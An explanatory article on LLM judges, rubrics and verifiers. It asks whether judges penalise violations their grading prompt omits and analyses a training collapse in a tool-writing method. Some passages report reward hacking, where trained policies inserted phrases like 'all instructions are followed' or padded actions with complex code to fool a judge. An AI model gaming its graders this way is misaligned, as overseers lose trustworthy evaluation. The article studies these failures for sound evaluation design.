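# Whether LLM judges penalise failures their grading prompt does not mention

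## LLM judges, rubrics and verifiers

An LLM judge is a large language model that developers prompt to grade text, usually text that another language model wrote. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because much of what language models produce, such as summaries, advice and replies to customers, has no answer key. They write instructions describing what they want, and use the judge's marks to compare systems and train new ones. Both uses rely on the instructions covering what matters. Often the instructions cover only part of it, because their writers left some requirements to a verifier, a separate program that checks the same output against fixed rules.

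Suppose a company uses a language model to draft replies to customers. Each reply must be under 100 words and include the customer's ticket number, and a short program rejects any reply that fails either test. An LLM judge also scores the replies, but its prompt asks only about tone and helpfulness. If a draft is warm and helpful but runs to 140 words and has no ticket number, the program will reject it. It is less clear whether the judge will lower its score for these failures, since its prompt mentions neither requirement.

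### What a judge receives and returns

According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on extracting the judging abilities of LLMs, a judge's prompt typically contains the user's request, one or more outputs to grade and the grading criteria. It may also contain a reference answer, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for factual tasks, where the judge may lack the right answer. For the support replies, the reference might be a reply that an experienced human agent wrote. It can show a rule without stating it. If the agent's reply is 80 words long and opens with the ticket number, the judge at least has a pattern to compare against.

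Some prompts include graded examples. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, lets users add sample answers with their correct verdicts. It balances passes and fails so that the judge does not simply learn that most answers pass. One kind of graded example is the scored counterexample, a faulty output shown in the judge's prompt with the low score it should get and the reason.

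The judge returns a score, a preference between outputs or a ranking, sometimes with a written explanation. Its answer can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the outputs and the randomness in text generation.

### Per-criterion and holistic grading

The written criteria, with their scales or weights, make up the rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define it formally as a set of criteria, and the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each. That is per-criterion grading: the judge gives a verdict on every criterion and a formula combines the verdicts. With weights w and verdicts v, a common version is

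score = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with three possible verdicts: yes counts as 1, part as 0.5 and no as 0. If the company gives tone a weight of 1 and helpfulness a weight of 2, a reply with a good tone that only partly solves the customer's problem scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 3, or about 0.67.

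Designers often use a separate model call for each criterion. The prompt in *Rubricon* (2026) has slots for one response and one criterion and allows only YES or NO as an answer. (The paper calls this judge a "verifier", a word that usually means a program.) The choice of judge made a large difference to scores in the same paper. Three models graded the same saved answers to medical questions against the same physician-written rubrics, and the average score was 0.74 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.68 with GPT-5 mini and 0.57 with Claude Sonnet 5. All three agreed on which of two training methods had produced the better answers.

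In holistic grading, the judge gives one score or preference for the whole output. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the judge has to give a single rating from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", and it decides how to weigh the three qualities.

Rao and Callison-Burch prefer separate criteria because a judge that considers everything at once tends to let its assessment of one quality influence its assessment of the others, and because a single number does not show which requirement failed. Weng and colleagues point out that separately judged criteria can miss how the parts of an answer work together, so they add a holistic score from 0 to 10 to their rubric score. A judge that gives a single number can also take off two points for a missing ticket number when no criterion mentions it, whereas a judge that answers yes or no to "Is the tone friendly?"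 can hardly reflect that omission in its answer.

### Pointwise scores and pairwise preferences

A pointwise judge scores one output at a time, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two, sometimes with the option of a tie. The choice of format affects what the judge reacts to. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested both formats with four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They rewrote the losing answer in pairs of answers to open-ended questions, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judges again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored each answer on its own.

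A second test used pairs in which both answers obeyed every formatting instruction, and the prompt told the judges to assess formatting. When judges scored each answer separately, they gave the two equal scores 85 to 93% of the time. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of cases and leaned towards the restyled answer. Although these models are now old, and preferring confident prose is different from noticing broken rules, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that judges react only to what their prompts name.

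### What a verifier adds

A verifier is a program that checks an output by fixed rules. For the support replies, it needs about two lines of code, one to count the words and one to search for the ticket number. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems, lists speed, low cost and reproducibility as advantages of such checks. They are also brittle, so a reply that writes the ticket number with a space in the middle may wrongly fail. Model-based graders handle such variation and open-ended answers, but they cost more, vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders.

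In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured how well each method does on each kind of rule. Each test item has an instruction and two responses, one of which breaks part of the instruction, and the method has to pick the better response. The figures are percentages of correct picks.

| Method | Length, format and keyword rules | Style and content rules | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
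| Judge only (Qwen2.5-72B) | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Judge only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Code plus judge (QwQ-32B) | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Several of these numbers are worse than chance, presumably because a method gets no credit when it rates the two responses equal. Code does better on rules that can be stated exactly, the judge does better on the rest, and the combination does better than either alone.

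The judges did worst on length and keyword rules, even though the instruction in each item stated the rule. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the trouble language models have with counting. A judge can therefore pass a reply that exceeds a word limit either because the prompt left out the limit or because the judge miscounted. An experiment on missing instructions has to distinguish these causes. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well count better.

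A verifier alone is not enough either, because a reply containing only the ticket number passes both of the company's tests. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes this problem in training, where a model rewarded only through a verifier can learn to satisfy the checkable constraints while the substance of its answers gets worse.

Most designers therefore split the work between an LLM judge and code. In Anthropic's example of a customer-service agent handling a refund, the judge's assertions cover empathy, a clear explanation and faithfulness to the company's policy. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund did not exceed $100 and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. This split is sensible, but it can leave a rule in the code that is not in the judge's prompt.

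### Hard constraints, coverage and sensitivity

A hard constraint is a rule whose violation makes an output fail whatever its other merits. Peng and colleagues and *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), both on training models to follow instructions, use the phrase more loosely for any rule that code can check, whether or not breaking it makes the output fail. In *VerIF* the reward is the average of the verifier's score and the judge's, each 0 or 1, so a reply that breaks the word limit but satisfies the judge still earns 0.5. If the company wants outputs that the verifier rejects to earn nothing, it can use gating, which sets the judge's contribution to zero for those outputs.

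An omitted constraint is a hard constraint that some other part of the system enforces but the judge's prompt does not state. Prompt coverage is the share of enforced hard constraints that the prompt does state. The support judge has a coverage of zero out of two. One added sentence about the word limit would bring it to one out of two. (The "coverage score" in Rao and Callison-Burch is something else, namely the weighted share of criteria that an output satisfies.)

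Coverage is a property of the prompt, and anyone with the prompt and the list of rules can work it out. How the judge behaves is a separate matter, and it takes an experiment to find out. The experimenter starts with a good output, adds one fault, leaves everything else alone and asks the judge to score both versions. The added fault is a planted violation, and the drop in score is the judge's sensitivity to it:

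sensitivity = score of the original − score of the altered version.

Suppose a judge gives 8 out of 10 to a reply that includes its ticket number, and the experimenter then deletes the number. If the new score is 8, the judge's sensitivity to that violation is 0, and if it is 5, the sensitivity is 3. Judges' scores vary from run to run, so the experimenter needs many such pairs of scores. Low coverage doesn't necessarily mean low sensitivity, since a judge may penalise a fault that its grading prompt doesn't mention. Nor does full coverage guarantee high sensitivity, as judges' trouble with counting shows.

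### Constraints a judge could infer and constraints it could not

Suppose the reply to the customer promises a refund by Friday, but the order record in the judge's prompt shows that the company has already refused one. Even though no criterion forbids false statements, a competent reader rating helpfulness will mark the reply down because the promise is worse than useless. The rule against false statements is an inferable constraint, meaning one that the prompt omits but a reader can infer from the purpose of the task.

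The 100-word limit is different because a reader cannot derive it from the task. A reader may find 140 words a bit long, but nothing in the task points to a limit of 100 rather than 150. In that sense the limit is arbitrary, even if the company had excellent reasons for it, perhaps to fit the reply into a text message. The ticket number is an intermediate case, because a judge with experience of customer service might expect one but another judge might not notice its absence.

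Software tests can enforce arbitrary requirements that even a competent programmer could not infer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from that programming benchmark. In one problem, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a solution that fixes the bug but uses another name fails. Tests for 35.5% of the audited problems required such implementation details, and tests for another 18.8% checked for functionality that the description had not asked for. These omissions are in the instructions to the model solving the problem, not in a judge's prompt, but a judge likewise cannot infer an arbitrary requirement that its prompt omits.

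A model can sometimes meet an unstated requirement from memory. In another problem, the tests checked for a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 supplied it, and its written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. So whether a requirement is inferable or arbitrary depends partly on what the model saw in training. A judge might know the naming conventions of a popular public library, but it will not know a rule that one company wrote last week for its own verifier.

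If judges penalise planted factual errors without being told to, that suggests they can enforce requirements they are able to infer. It is very little evidence about whether they would enforce a word limit or a required function name that the grading prompt leaves out, since they would have no way to infer either.

### Training on the scores

In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) produces outputs, each output receives a number (the reward), and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In a widely used family of methods, the policy writes several outputs for the same prompt (Peng and colleagues use 16, Rao and Callison-Burch use 8), and the training program compares each reward with the group's average. Outputs above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. If the support judge gives four drafts 5, 6, 6 and 9, the average is 6.5 and training pushes the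 policy towards the draft with the 9. If that is the 140-word draft without a ticket number, and only the judge's score counts, the company is training its model to write replies that its own verifier will reject. The policy can thus learn to repeat a mistake that, in a one-off evaluation, would mislead whoever reads the results.

Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) claim in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* that a judge cannot penalise a failure it was not told to look for. Does this hold generally, or do judges notice some violations that their prompts leave out, and if so, which? When judges miss a violation, does adding a scored counterexample to the prompt help more than just stating the rule? And how can a team check that the judge's prompt covers every rule the team enforces, including rules nobody remembers writing?

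## A training run in which the judge prompt left out a verifier rule

Tam and colleagues based their claim on a training run that went wrong while they were developing SMITH, a method for training one language model both to write software tools and to use them. The model improved for five steps, then began writing tools that no other program could call, because each tool's description named a function that was missing from the code. Their verifier checked for this fault, but their judge's prompt did not mention it. They concluded that this mismatch had helped cause the failure. They document the case in unusual detail, and several of their figures count against that explanation.

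### How SMITH scored a tool

The policy in this run was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. In each tool-building task, it received four questions of one type, such as finding least common multiples or solving polynomial equations, with their answers. It had to write a Python function that answers questions of that type, along with a schema, which is a structured description of the function's name and parameters. A model that later uses the tool sees only the schema. If the schema names a function that is not in the code, every call fails, even if the code is good.

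Three components scored each tool. A structural verifier checked that the function in the schema existed in the code and that the parameters matched. An evaluator, another language model, tried to answer eight test questions with the tool, and the share it got right became the tool's test score. The judge, the larger model Qwen3-30B, read the code and the schema and graded their quality. The total reward was the sum of the three scores, with the judge's score at half weight.

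The policy's instructions stated that the name in the schema must match the function's name exactly. According to Tam and colleagues, the judge's prompt told it to reward descriptive names and code that splits a job among several smaller functions, but left out the rule that the function in the schema must exist. A competent judge could infer that rule, since a description of a missing function is useless. If the judge still ignored the fault, that would be stronger evidence for Tam and colleagues' claim than ignoring a missed word limit would be.

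### The collapse after step 5

Tam and colleagues logged seven training steps, each with a new batch of tools. The percentages are shares of the batch, and the scores are averages.

| Step | Function missing | Parameters do not match | All rejected at first check | Test score | Judge score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4% | 11.5% | 34.9% | 0.386 | 0.460 | 1.363 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 2.1% | 10.4% | 0.466 | 0.614 | 1.809 |
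| 3 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.557 | 0.670 | 2.026 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 3.6% | 9.4% | 0.684 | 0.710 | 2.043 |
| 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.662 | 0.722 | 2.123 |
| 6 | 13.5% | 10.4% | 23.9% | 0.500 | 0.561 | 1.641 |
| 7 | 14.1% | 14.1% | 28.6% | 0.332 | 0.453 | 1.402 |

The share of tools with missing functions fell to zero by step 5, despite a rise at step 4. It was back up to 13.5% at step 6, and by step 7 the average total reward had fallen by a third.

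In the example Tam and colleagues give, the schema describes a function called `find_lcm`, but the code has no top-level function of that name. They call this naming drift. The policy wrote code with several plausible function names, but its schema referred to one that the code did not use. In a hypothetical case, the code defines `lcm_of_pair` and `lcm_of_list`, both correct, but the schema describes `find_lcm`. A reviewer reading for style might like the code, but a program that calls `find_lcm` gets an error.

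Elsewhere, Tam and colleagues give a rejection rate of 19.3% for step 6 (46 of 238 tools), lower than the 23.9% in the table. Both figures probably describe the same 46 tools. The percentages in the table all fit a batch of 192, give or take a tenth of a point, and 46 out of 192 is 24%. The total of 238 is 192 plus the 46 rejected tools, and the total for step 5, 197, is 192 plus that step's 5 rejected tools. The log's totals therefore seem to include every rejected tool twice. If so, the table is right and the policy went from 0 missing functions to 26 in one step.

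The average total reward logged at step 5, 2.12, is higher than the formula in the paper allows. Under that formula, the structural score in this run could be at most 1, so the average total could be at most 1 + 0.662 + (0.5 × 0.722), or about 2.02. Either the judge had more weight than the formula gives it, or the reward had another part that the formula omits.

### The explanation and the repair

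Tam and colleagues attribute the collapse to a coding habit that the policy took too far. In steps 3 to 5, tools with several helper functions tended to answer more test questions, and the judge also favoured that style, so the policy learned to write more such code. By step 6 it was writing elaborate sets of functions and failing to match the schema to the right one.

Tam and colleagues think the drift persisted because the verifier and the judge penalised it differently. If the function was missing, the verifier gave the tool zero and processing stopped, but the judge only halved the score. Any credit the judge gives a broken tool offsets part of the verifier's penalty, and they call this a gradient leak.

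They repaired the judge's prompt in three ways. They told the judge to check first that the name in the schema appears in the code as a top-level function, and to give zero for both schema–code alignment and overall quality if it does not. They added two scored counterexamples, a tool with naming drift and a "thin wrapper" (a function that does little except pass its input to another function). They also rewrote the scale for code clarity, which now gives thin wrappers 1 or 2 out of 5 and marks down code with several functions when the one in the schema does not do the work itself.

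They also changed the program that adjusts the judge's score after the judge has returned it:

| Fault that the program finds | Adjustment before the repair | Adjustment after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Code with a syntax error | Score becomes −0.5 | Score becomes −0.5 |
| Function in the schema is missing | Score is halved | Score becomes 0 |
| Milder faults, such as parameters that do not match | Score is halved | Score is halved |

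They draw five lessons from the episode. A fault that earns zero from the verifier should also earn zero from the judge. The judge's prompt should state every hard constraint that the verifier enforces, ideally with a scored counterexample. Designers should log each kind of violation separately, let the verifier handle any structural rule that code can check exactly, and consider gating the judge's score.

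The repair does not fully follow the lesson about zeros. The verifier's first check also rejects tools with mismatched parameters, but the repaired program still only halves the judge's score for them. The advice on logging is sound but would not have given early warning here. Tam and colleagues write that the coming failure was visible only in the separate mismatch rates, but at step 5 the rate of missing functions was zero and the rate of mismatched parameters was 2.6%, close to its lowest. An alarm on either rate would have gone off at step 6, after the damage had begun.

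### Whether the judge overlooked the fault

A few lines of ordinary code halved the penalty because the program had already found that the function was missing, so the halving does not show that the judge was lenient about this fault. The judge had scored the tool earlier, and its score could have been high or low. Tam and colleagues do not report the judge's scores for tools with a missing function, so they do not directly measure its sensitivity to the fault. Once the program sets the score to zero, a broken tool gets no credit from the judge, whatever the prompt contains.

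It is also doubtful that the judge ever saw these tools. Tam and colleagues state that processing stopped for any tool that failed the verifier's first check, and that the judge therefore never observed naming drift directly. But they also write that the judge gave high clarity marks whether or not the function was present, and that its partial credit reinforced the broken tools. If the judge never received those tools, it could not have given them credit, and gating would have changed nothing because stopping early already had the same effect.

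The log fits early stopping better. Suppose that rejected tools count as zero in the average judge score, as Tam and colleagues say they do in the average test score. Then the tools that passed the first check averaged 0.722 / 0.974 at step 5 and 0.561 / 0.761 at step 6, which is 0.74 both times. The larger number of rejected tools would explain the whole fall in the judge score at step 6, with no partial credit for any of them. Other combinations of scores could produce the same averages, so this evidence is only suggestive.

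Even if the judge did score some broken tools, the timing is wrong for the leak to have started the collapse. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) starts from the principle that training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. The policy that wrote the tools at step 6 had just learned from the scores at step 5, when no tool had a missing function. At step 1, about 45 in a batch of 192 had one, but the rate then fell almost to zero. Tam and colleagues mention no change to the judge's prompt or the penalty in those steps. If the same flawed reward was in place throughout, missing functions nearly disappeared under it before they came back.

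This objection does not rule out the explanation from style. At step 5 the judge could have favoured code with many helper functions in tools that were still valid, and the policy could have taken the habit further at step 6. But then most of the repair would not have helped. No tool at step 5 broke the rule about missing functions, so neither the new instruction nor the new zero would have changed any judge score at that step. The rewritten clarity scale might have, since it marks down some code with several functions even when the function in the schema exists, but that is a new style preference, and the verifier has no such rule. The test score, which had twice the judge's weight, also rewarded helper functions, because tools with them answered more questions.

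Mismatched parameters also became more common, rising from 2.6% at step 5 to 10.4% and then 14.1%. Naming drift does not obviously explain this increase. The judge prompt in Tam and colleagues' paper includes an instruction to compare parameter names and types. If the prompt in this run did too, a fault it covered increased along with one it left out. Perhaps code with many functions makes both mistakes more likely, or the policy may have become worse at matching schemas to code for reasons that had little to do with the judge.

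### The evaluator update between steps 5 and 6

Another possible cause of the collapse is a change in the evaluator's weights. The evaluator was the original Qwen model until step 5. The training program, which was set to update the evaluator every five steps, then loaded the policy's latest weights into it, and the collapse came immediately afterwards.

Tam and colleagues consider the update a minor factor. They found no connection errors or crashes during evaluation. The tools that reached the evaluator at step 6 answered 5.26 of the 8 test questions on average, slightly below the 5.44 at step 5. The average test score fell mainly because many more tools failed the first check and automatically scored zero.

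They could have made a stronger argument from the order of events. The policy wrote the tools for step 6 before the updated evaluator had scored anything, so that evaluator's scores cannot have trained it to write the wrong names. The verifier also finds those names without the evaluator. The update could have caused the jump at step 6 only indirectly, for example if loading the new weights had disturbed the policy's text generation, and the account contains no evidence of this.

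At step 7, the average test score was 0.332 and 28.6% of tools had failed the first check, so the tools that passed must have averaged about 0.46, or 3.7 questions out of 8, the lowest of the seven steps. Rejected tools explain only about half of the fall in the test score between steps 5 and 7. For the rest, either the valid tools had become worse, the updated evaluator was worse at using them, or the batch happened to contain harder tasks. The policy had also learned from one round of the new evaluator's scores by then. Tam and colleagues' reasons for discounting the update all concern step 6 and do not establish what happened at step 7.

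### No measurement of the repair

The account of the failure ends with the repair and the lessons. It includes no mismatch rates from a later run to show whether the new prompt reduced naming drift.

The main experiments in the paper do not compare one judge prompt with another. In one of them, Tam and colleagues removed the judge from the finished system. On types of reasoning task that the policy had not trained on, accuracy was 78.3% with the judge and 67.8% without it. On GQA, a set of questions about images, it was 42.6% either way. Having a judge evidently helped on some tasks. In a separate experiment, they let the policy act as its own judge, which changed the model doing the grading but kept the prompt the same.

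The success of the finished system doesn't show that the prompt repair worked either, because Tam and colleagues changed other things too. In the final version, the structural score gives credit only if the name and the parameters both match, while the earlier version gave half credit for each. That change could have reduced naming drift by itself. In the appendix on the failure, they also describe the final judge as a copy of the policy, but in the main text they describe it as an external 30B model.

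It is unclear whether the final judge used the repaired prompt. The prompt that Tam and colleagues print as complete lacks both the new instruction about missing functions and the two new counterexamples. Its clarity scale also rewards "well-decomposed" arguments, but this refers to how a function takes its input and does not encourage writing many helper functions. If the prompt in the failed run had the same wording, it did less to encourage that style than they suggest. They may have printed a different version from the one used in that run.

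### What one case can establish

The case shows that a team can put a rule in the verifier and leave it out of the judge's prompt without noticing. The same team was responsible for both, the rule was simple, and the policy's own instructions contained it, yet the team found the omission only when it investigated a failure. Other teams that combine a verifier with a judge could easily make the same mistake, and stating the missing rule in the judge's prompt takes only one sentence.

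Other papers report that explicit instructions to a judge fixed a problem in training. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, the policy learned to insert phrases such as "all instructions are followed" into its answers. It stopped after the researchers added two criteria telling the judge, which the paper calls a "rubric verifier", to look for such tricks. In *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, a policy learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code that led the judge to pass them wrongly, until the researchers added a check on style. In both cases the judge clearly accepted the faulty outputs, whereas the SMITH account does not prove that its judge did. But these policies had found ways to mislead a judge, while a policy that forgets a function's name is making an ordinary mistake, and a judge might miss one kind of failure and catch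 the other.

A single run cannot show that the omission caused the collapse, because there is no matching run with a complete prompt for comparison. It also cannot show how often such omissions do harm. Lyu and colleagues had 36 main runs with seven judges and recorded before training which fault they expected each policy to exploit first, whereas Tam and colleagues worked out their explanation after seeing the result. Outcomes in the larger study also varied considerably between runs. Three policies that initially produced each fault at different rates were trained with the same judge, and only one learned to exploit it, so any one of those runs alone could have given a misleading impression of that judge.

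The materials for a better test of the SMITH explanation probably still exist. Tam and colleagues could take the 26 tools with missing functions from step 6, make a corrected copy of each by changing only the name in the schema, and have the judge score both versions with the old prompt and the new one. Those 104 judge calls would show directly whether the judge penalises a missing function that the prompt does not mention. They could also test whether the prompt matters in training by restarting from the step 5 checkpoint and running a few more steps several times with each prompt, keeping the evaluator and penalty code the same. A full SMITH training run took 36 to 72 hours on a single GPU, so a set of short reruns would be feasible.

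## What follows from how the score is computed

Tam and colleagues claim that a judge cannot penalise a failure it was not told to look for. Looking at how the score is computed from the judge's answers can settle part of this claim, because the computation limits what the judge can penalise. These limits differ between per-criterion and holistic grading.

### Faults that change no verdict

Suppose a rubric for the support replies has five criteria of equal weight: tone, helpfulness, accuracy, grammar and a clear next step. A reply that meets all five scores 5/5, or 1.0. If an experimenter deletes the ticket number and the judge still answers yes to all five questions, the score is still 1.0. In general, if the fault lowers the verdicts by d₁ to dₙ,

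sensitivity = (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

A fault that changes no verdict therefore has a sensitivity of exactly zero, however serious it is. The judge's written explanation may even list the missing number as a fault, but the formula uses only the verdicts.

A per-criterion judge can still penalise an unlisted fault, because the fault can affect its verdict on a criterion meant for something else. For example, a judge might decide that a reply without a ticket number fails a criterion requiring a clear next step. This is more likely with broad criteria than with narrow ones, but only an experiment can show how often it happens.

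*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on medical rubrics, reports a small experiment in which researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how a weighted-sum reward changed. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3 points on average, whereas a harmless paraphrase changed it by about one point. The paper attributes this to the lack of a criterion forbidding such a test. A competent reader could infer that the test is a fault, so the result suggests that a judge scoring each criterion separately can fail to penalise even inferable faults. However, the added test may have earned credit under other criteria that hid a small penalty, since naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points.

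### Rules that the rubric lists but prices too low

Adding the missing rule to the rubric makes a penalty possible but does not make it large enough. If the company adds its word limit as a sixth criterion of equal weight, a reply that breaks only that rule still scores 5/6, or 0.83, while the verifier gives it zero.

Giving the word limit a heavier weight only slowly lowers the score of a response that exceeds the limit but meets the other five criteria. If the word limit has weight W and the others each have weight 1, the response scores 5/(5 + W), which never reaches zero. A penalty criterion can bring the score to zero. In the formula that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses, a penalty criterion has a negative weight, the divisor includes only the positive weights, and a final step raises any negative total to zero.

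| Treatment of the word limit in the rubric | Score of a reply that breaks only the word limit |
|---|---|
| Not listed | 1.0 |
| Sixth criterion, weight 1 | 0.83 |
| Sixth criterion, weight 5 | 0.5 |
| Penalty criterion, weight −5 | 0 |
| Veto | 0 |

A veto multiplies the whole score by the verdict on the hard constraint, so a verdict of 0 makes the whole score 0. *CARE* (2026) does this for criteria that it adds during training to stop the policy from exploiting the judge. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers answering questions about images, a confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels the credit for both the answer and the other criteria. Both papers call the judge a "verifier". *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if the output fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and applies a similar rule to format faults such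 as repetition loops.

The scoring formula does not always match the rubric writers' own definitions. The prompt for generating rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) defines an essential item as one whose "omission invalidates the response". But in a weighted sum, one of the paper's ways of combining verdicts, omitting such an item lowers the score only by that item's share of the weight. The reduction can be small, as in the medical test, where deleting the most important recommendation from an answer lowered the reward by 0.9 points.

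Giving every criterion a veto would be a mistake. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), on building test tasks for AI agents, defines such a reward as the product of all the verdicts and notes that it is very sparse. If a policy meets each of six criteria 80% of the time, independently, it meets all six only 26% of the time. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each medical rubric into a single all-or-nothing verdict, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the groups of sampled answers, so the policy could learn nothing from those groups. A veto also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. If a judge fails a tenth of valid replies because it miscounts their words, those replies earn nothing, so length rules should be checked in code.

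A veto depends on the rubric listing the rule. It corrects the price of a violation, and does nothing about an omitted constraint.

### What a holistic judge can and cannot add

A holistic judge can deduct points for a missing ticket number that no criterion mentions, so its sensitivity to an omitted constraint can be positive, though it can also be zero or negative.

Sensitivity is negative when the fault comes with something that the prompt rewards. Suppose a 95-word reply scores 7, and a 140-word version that breaks the word limit by adding a troubleshooting tip scores 8 because the prompt asks for helpfulness. The judge's sensitivity to breaking the word limit is −1. An experimenter cannot fully separate the two effects, because making a reply longer means adding words that may be useful. Deleting a ticket number is a cleaner test because it adds no content that the judge could reward.

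SMITH's judge also counts as holistic, because it scored several qualities separately but only the overall score entered the reward. The arithmetic of per-criterion grading therefore does not mean the judge had to ignore a missing function.

Employment and business contracts never list every duty, and people fill the gaps by considering what their community regards as wrong. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to these contracts and argues that AI systems will need technical tools to fill gaps in the same way. A language model has read a great deal about what people expect of a helpful reply, so it plausibly fills some gaps already.

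An LLM judge cannot infer an arbitrary rule that its prompt omits. Suppose two companies use the same judge and the same prompt. One rejects replies over 100 words and the other rejects replies over 150, but neither tells the judge its limit. If both submit the same 120-word reply, the judge receives identical input and, apart from randomness, must return the same score. That score cannot be right for both companies, because the reply breaks one company's rule and obeys the other's. If many companies set a limit near 100 words, a very good judge might deduct half a point, but it would deduct the same amount for both companies.

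This argument does not depend on the judge's ability, so a better model would not help. It would help if the companies stated their limits, or if the user's request in the judge's prompt already contained them. An 80-word reference reply would not show which limit applies, since it is consistent with either, but a 120-word counterexample scored "zero, over the limit" would rule out a limit of 150.

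Tam and colleagues' claim is therefore correct for arbitrary rules that the judge never sees, and for per-criterion judges whose verdicts stay the same. For holistic judges, and for rules that a judge can infer, the claim is empirical and may be false.

### Adding the judge's score to the verifier's

Tam and colleagues argue that partial credit from a judge can teach a policy to produce broken outputs. In the failed SMITH run, a tool that the verifier rejected got zero for its structure and for the test questions, so its reward came only from the judge's score, weighted at 0.5. If the judge gave such a tool 0.4, the tool would earn 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

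Training makes such a tool more or less likely depending on its advantage, which in their account is its reward minus the mean reward of its group. A tool with a reward of 0.2 has a positive advantage only if the group's mean is below 0.2. A rejected tool's reward is at most 0.5, even with a perfect judge score of 1, so its advantage can be positive only if the mean is below 0.5.

Most groups in a healthy run are far from that. For example, suppose the verifier passes six tools in a group of eight and rejects two. The six earn 2.0 each, roughly the average in SMITH's better steps. With gating, which sets the judge's contribution to zero for rejected outputs, the other two earn 0.

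| | Reward of rejected tools | Group mean | Advantage of passing tools | Advantage of rejected tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores added | 0.2 | 1.55 | +0.45 | −1.35 |
| Judge gated | 0 | 1.50 | +0.50 | −1.50 |

Without gating, training still pushes the policy away from the rejected tools, but 10% less strongly. Two passing tools at 2.0 keep the mean of a group of eight at 0.5 or above. Tam and colleagues' phrase "gradient leak" describes this weaker penalty well, but their statement that the policy is "actively reinforced" towards broken outputs applies only to groups where nearly everything fails. In the step before SMITH's collapse, the verifier rejected five tools in the entire batch, so every group of eight had at least three that passed.

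Even the 10% can disappear. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the standard method of this type, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When a group contains only two reward values, this division cancels out the size of the gap between them. In the example above, the rejected tools get an advantage of −1.62 and the passing ones +0.54, with or without gating.

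The leak can be much worse if the training program normalises each reward separately before adding them, as Liu and colleagues propose. Suppose the judge gives the six passing tools 0.8 and the two broken ones 0.9 because it scores their style higher. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that small preference into +1.62 for the broken tools on the judge's part of the reward. At half weight, their combined advantage is −1.62 + 0.81 = −0.81, before a final rescaling across the batch. With gating, it is −1.62 − 0.81 = −2.43. The final SMITH system passes the judge's score to training as a separate reward, so this case may apply to it.

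### Groups in which every output fails

Suppose the verifier rejects all eight tools in a group and the judge gives seven of them 0.4 and one 0.5. Their rewards are 0.2 and 0.25, and the tool the judge scored highest has an advantage of about +0.04, so training makes that broken tool more likely. If the program divides by the standard deviation, the advantage grows to +2.47, the same as a single working tool would get in a group with seven equally scored broken ones.

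The reason for the judge's preference determines what the policy learns from such a group. A judge without access to the omitted rule ranks the outputs on other qualities. This does no direct harm if those qualities are unrelated to the rule. But if the judge ranks longer replies higher and all eight are over the word limit, training will push the policy further over it.

Groups in which every output fails are rare for easy rules and common for hard tasks. If the policy passes with probability p, and outputs are independent, all eight outputs in a group fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. At the 34.9% rejection rate in SMITH's first step, about one group in 4,500 would fail entirely. At a 90% rejection rate, 43% of groups would. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that, before training, small Qwen2.5 models earned no reward at all on 42 to 46% of problems in the MATH dataset and on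 about 80% in the harder DAPO-MATH.

None of this can happen if rejected outputs never reach the judge, which was probably the case in SMITH.

### Gating and ranking only the outputs that pass

With gating, a broken output cannot gain any reward from an omission in the judge's prompt. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) uses a similar gate for a different additional reward, based on how closely an output's training signal matches an expert's. The paper points out that the gate also saves computation, because the program calculates that reward only for outputs that pass. Liu and colleagues describe a general version, in which one reward counts only when another reaches a threshold. In their experiments, this method improved performance on the more important objective more than a larger weight did.

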